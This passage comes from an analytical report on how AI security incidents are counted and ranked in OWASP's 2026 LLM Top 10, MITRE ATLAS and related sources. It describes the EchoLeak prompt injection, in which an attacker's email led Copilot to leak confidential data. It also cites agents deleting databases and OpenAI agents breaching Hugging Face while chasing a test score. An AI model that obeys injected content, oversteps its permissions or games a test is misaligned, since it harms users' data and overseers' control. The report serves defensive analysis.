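EchoLeak involved all three. The attacker's email was a prompt injection, Copilot's software mishandled the resulting image link, and the impact was the disclosure of confidential data. If a classifier can give the case only one label and the report focuses on the stolen data, that label will be Sensitive Information Disclosure. A hundred cases labeled this way would all count toward that entry and none toward Prompt Injection.

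If this happened often, impacts should rank high in the incident data and entry points should rank low. The known results partly fit this pattern. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation, both impacts, ranked near the top, while Prompt Injection, an entry point, ranked below tenth. But Excessive Agency, an amplifier, also ranked high. Unbounded Consumption is an impact, but Help Net Security attributes its rise to the practitioners' vote.

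Some entries in the diagram also have more than one role. Eric (2026) explains in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that dashed outlines mark entries that belong to more than one ring, and that all four amplifiers have them. Excessive Agency, for example, can be the starting point if an agent calls a tool that someone has already compromised. Two careful people could therefore label the same record differently, even without any program errors.

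A fairly small study would settle much of this. Two people could check 200 random records from Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency for evidence of an injected instruction. If 60 records had it, injections would be far more common than the ranking suggests, but if only two did, the labels would not be the problem.

On the present evidence, the mix of databases and the choice of labels are at least as likely to explain the low count as strong defences are. These explanations require no assumption about how well companies protect themselves, and they also help explain why Misinformation ranks high. First place may still be right, because an attack that can lead to theft, fraud and deleted files deserves attention even if its victims appear under other headings. However, the support for that ranking comes from OWASP's vote rather than its incident data.

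### What the rise of Excessive Agency shows

The Excessive Agency entry is the best evidence in OWASP's data that the threat has moved towards agents. Help Net Security reports that expert opinion and incident data both showed damage occurring in deployed agents. NTT Data Intellilink (2026), a Japanese technology company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text and concludes that a risk people had long expected is now appearing in practice.

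That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns harm done through agents, not only attacks on them. Excessive Agency covers accidents, so both the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database and a hijacked agent that deleted the same files could count towards it. A rise in the entry might reflect more attackers or just more agents with too many permissions.

Agents have become more common. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, and that by 2026 agents with memory and tool access had become the norm. Incidents would probably have risen even if each agent had been no more dangerous than before. OWASP doesn't divide its figures by the number of agents in use, so they can't show whether the risk per agent rose or fell.

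Larry Maccherone of Lumenize is sceptical about the new rank. He argues that AI systems need enough freedom to find and repair their own weaknesses, and that restricting that freedom will leave companies less secure. His argument is about the remedy, so even if he is right, it doesn't show that agents with broad permissions have caused less damage than the incidents suggest.

### Have the older risks declined?

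Misinformation is the entry closest to the content risks that dominated earlier taxonomies. It ranks near the top among the incidents, which suggests that those risks persist. Voters may have underrated it because false answers are familiar and usually involve no attacker.

OWASP widened the entry in 2026, though, so some of its incidents may be of a new kind. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. With more access, the same assistant might "repair" the imaginary flaw in a live system. The error is still false content, but the damage comes from an action. To find out whether the old problem is shrinking, someone would have to separate false answers that misled a person from those that triggered another program.

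Model risks also remain on the list, with "Supply Chain" and "Data and Model Poisoning" still in the top five. Akamai, an internet-services company, says the 2026 edition largely keeps the existing risks but refines their definitions and changes their order. The list still names ten threats, although Citadelo counts 122 pages in the new edition and 46 in the old one.

### Other records of incidents

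OWASP also publishes a round-up of individual cases. According to Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, the April 2026 edition covers eight major incidents from 1 January to 11 April and maps each to both Top 10 lists. The round-up is useful for its details of the cases, but the eight were chosen for their importance, so their number is not evidence of how common such incidents are or whether they are increasing.

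One of the eight is the breach of Mexican government agencies, in which attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and help develop exploits. The attack did not require the agencies to use any AI themselves. A count of "agent incidents" that includes it alongside EchoLeak would combine two problems with different defences. The agencies needed better ordinary security. To protect Copilot's users from EchoLeak, Microsoft had to limit what the assistant could do with an outsider's email.

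Anthropic's study of banned accounts compared two periods and found a larger share of risky accounts in the second. These accounts used AI as a tool, so the rise is at most evidence that criminals are doing more with AI. It doesn't show how often they attack other people's agents.

MITRE's maturity labels come closer to showing whether the threat itself has moved. Only two of the 14 techniques in its OpenClaw investigation had the "realized" label. Data destruction through an agent's tool now has it too. So criminals have begun to use some of these methods, but at the time of the investigation, most of the OpenClaw techniques had only been demonstrated by researchers. The two-in-14 figure covers one product's techniques, not every agent entry in ATLAS, and the labels don't measure harm.

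### Does the NSFOCUS chronology hold up?

NSFOCUS describes a shift from content in 2024 to MCP and other protocols in 2025, then to attacks on an agent's intent in 2026. This is believable as a history of what security companies were working on. The spread of tools and agents gave them new systems to protect, and OWASP and MITRE both added agent entries in the same period.

The idea that harm has moved from content to newer concerns is largely unsupported. Misinformation ranks near the top of OWASP's incidents in 2026, which it should not if content had given way to those concerns. The supposed year of protocols is hard to test because OWASP's language-model list has no entry for MCP. A malicious tool might appear under Supply Chain, Prompt Injection or Excessive Agency, depending on which part of the attack the record described.

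The prediction for 2026 is somewhat better supported, since both of OWASP's sources point to agents. But "intent sovereignty" is about stopping attackers from manipulating agents, which they usually do through prompt injection, the entry with the weakest support in the incidents. In the year's largest agent incident, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, with no attacker manipulating them. A company that followed NSFOCUS's account closely might invest in detecting manipulated agents and give too little attention to agents that cause damage without an attacker's involvement.

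The evidence for a shift towards multimodal attacks is weaker still. OWASP's ranking doesn't separate attacks through images and audio from other prompt injections. Real harm from manipulated images also isn't new, as the tax-invoice fraud in ATLAS's 2020 case study shows. That attack fooled a system that checked faces, whereas the newer ones give instructions to a model that can act on them. Laboratory tests show that the newer attacks work, but there is no count of victims yet.
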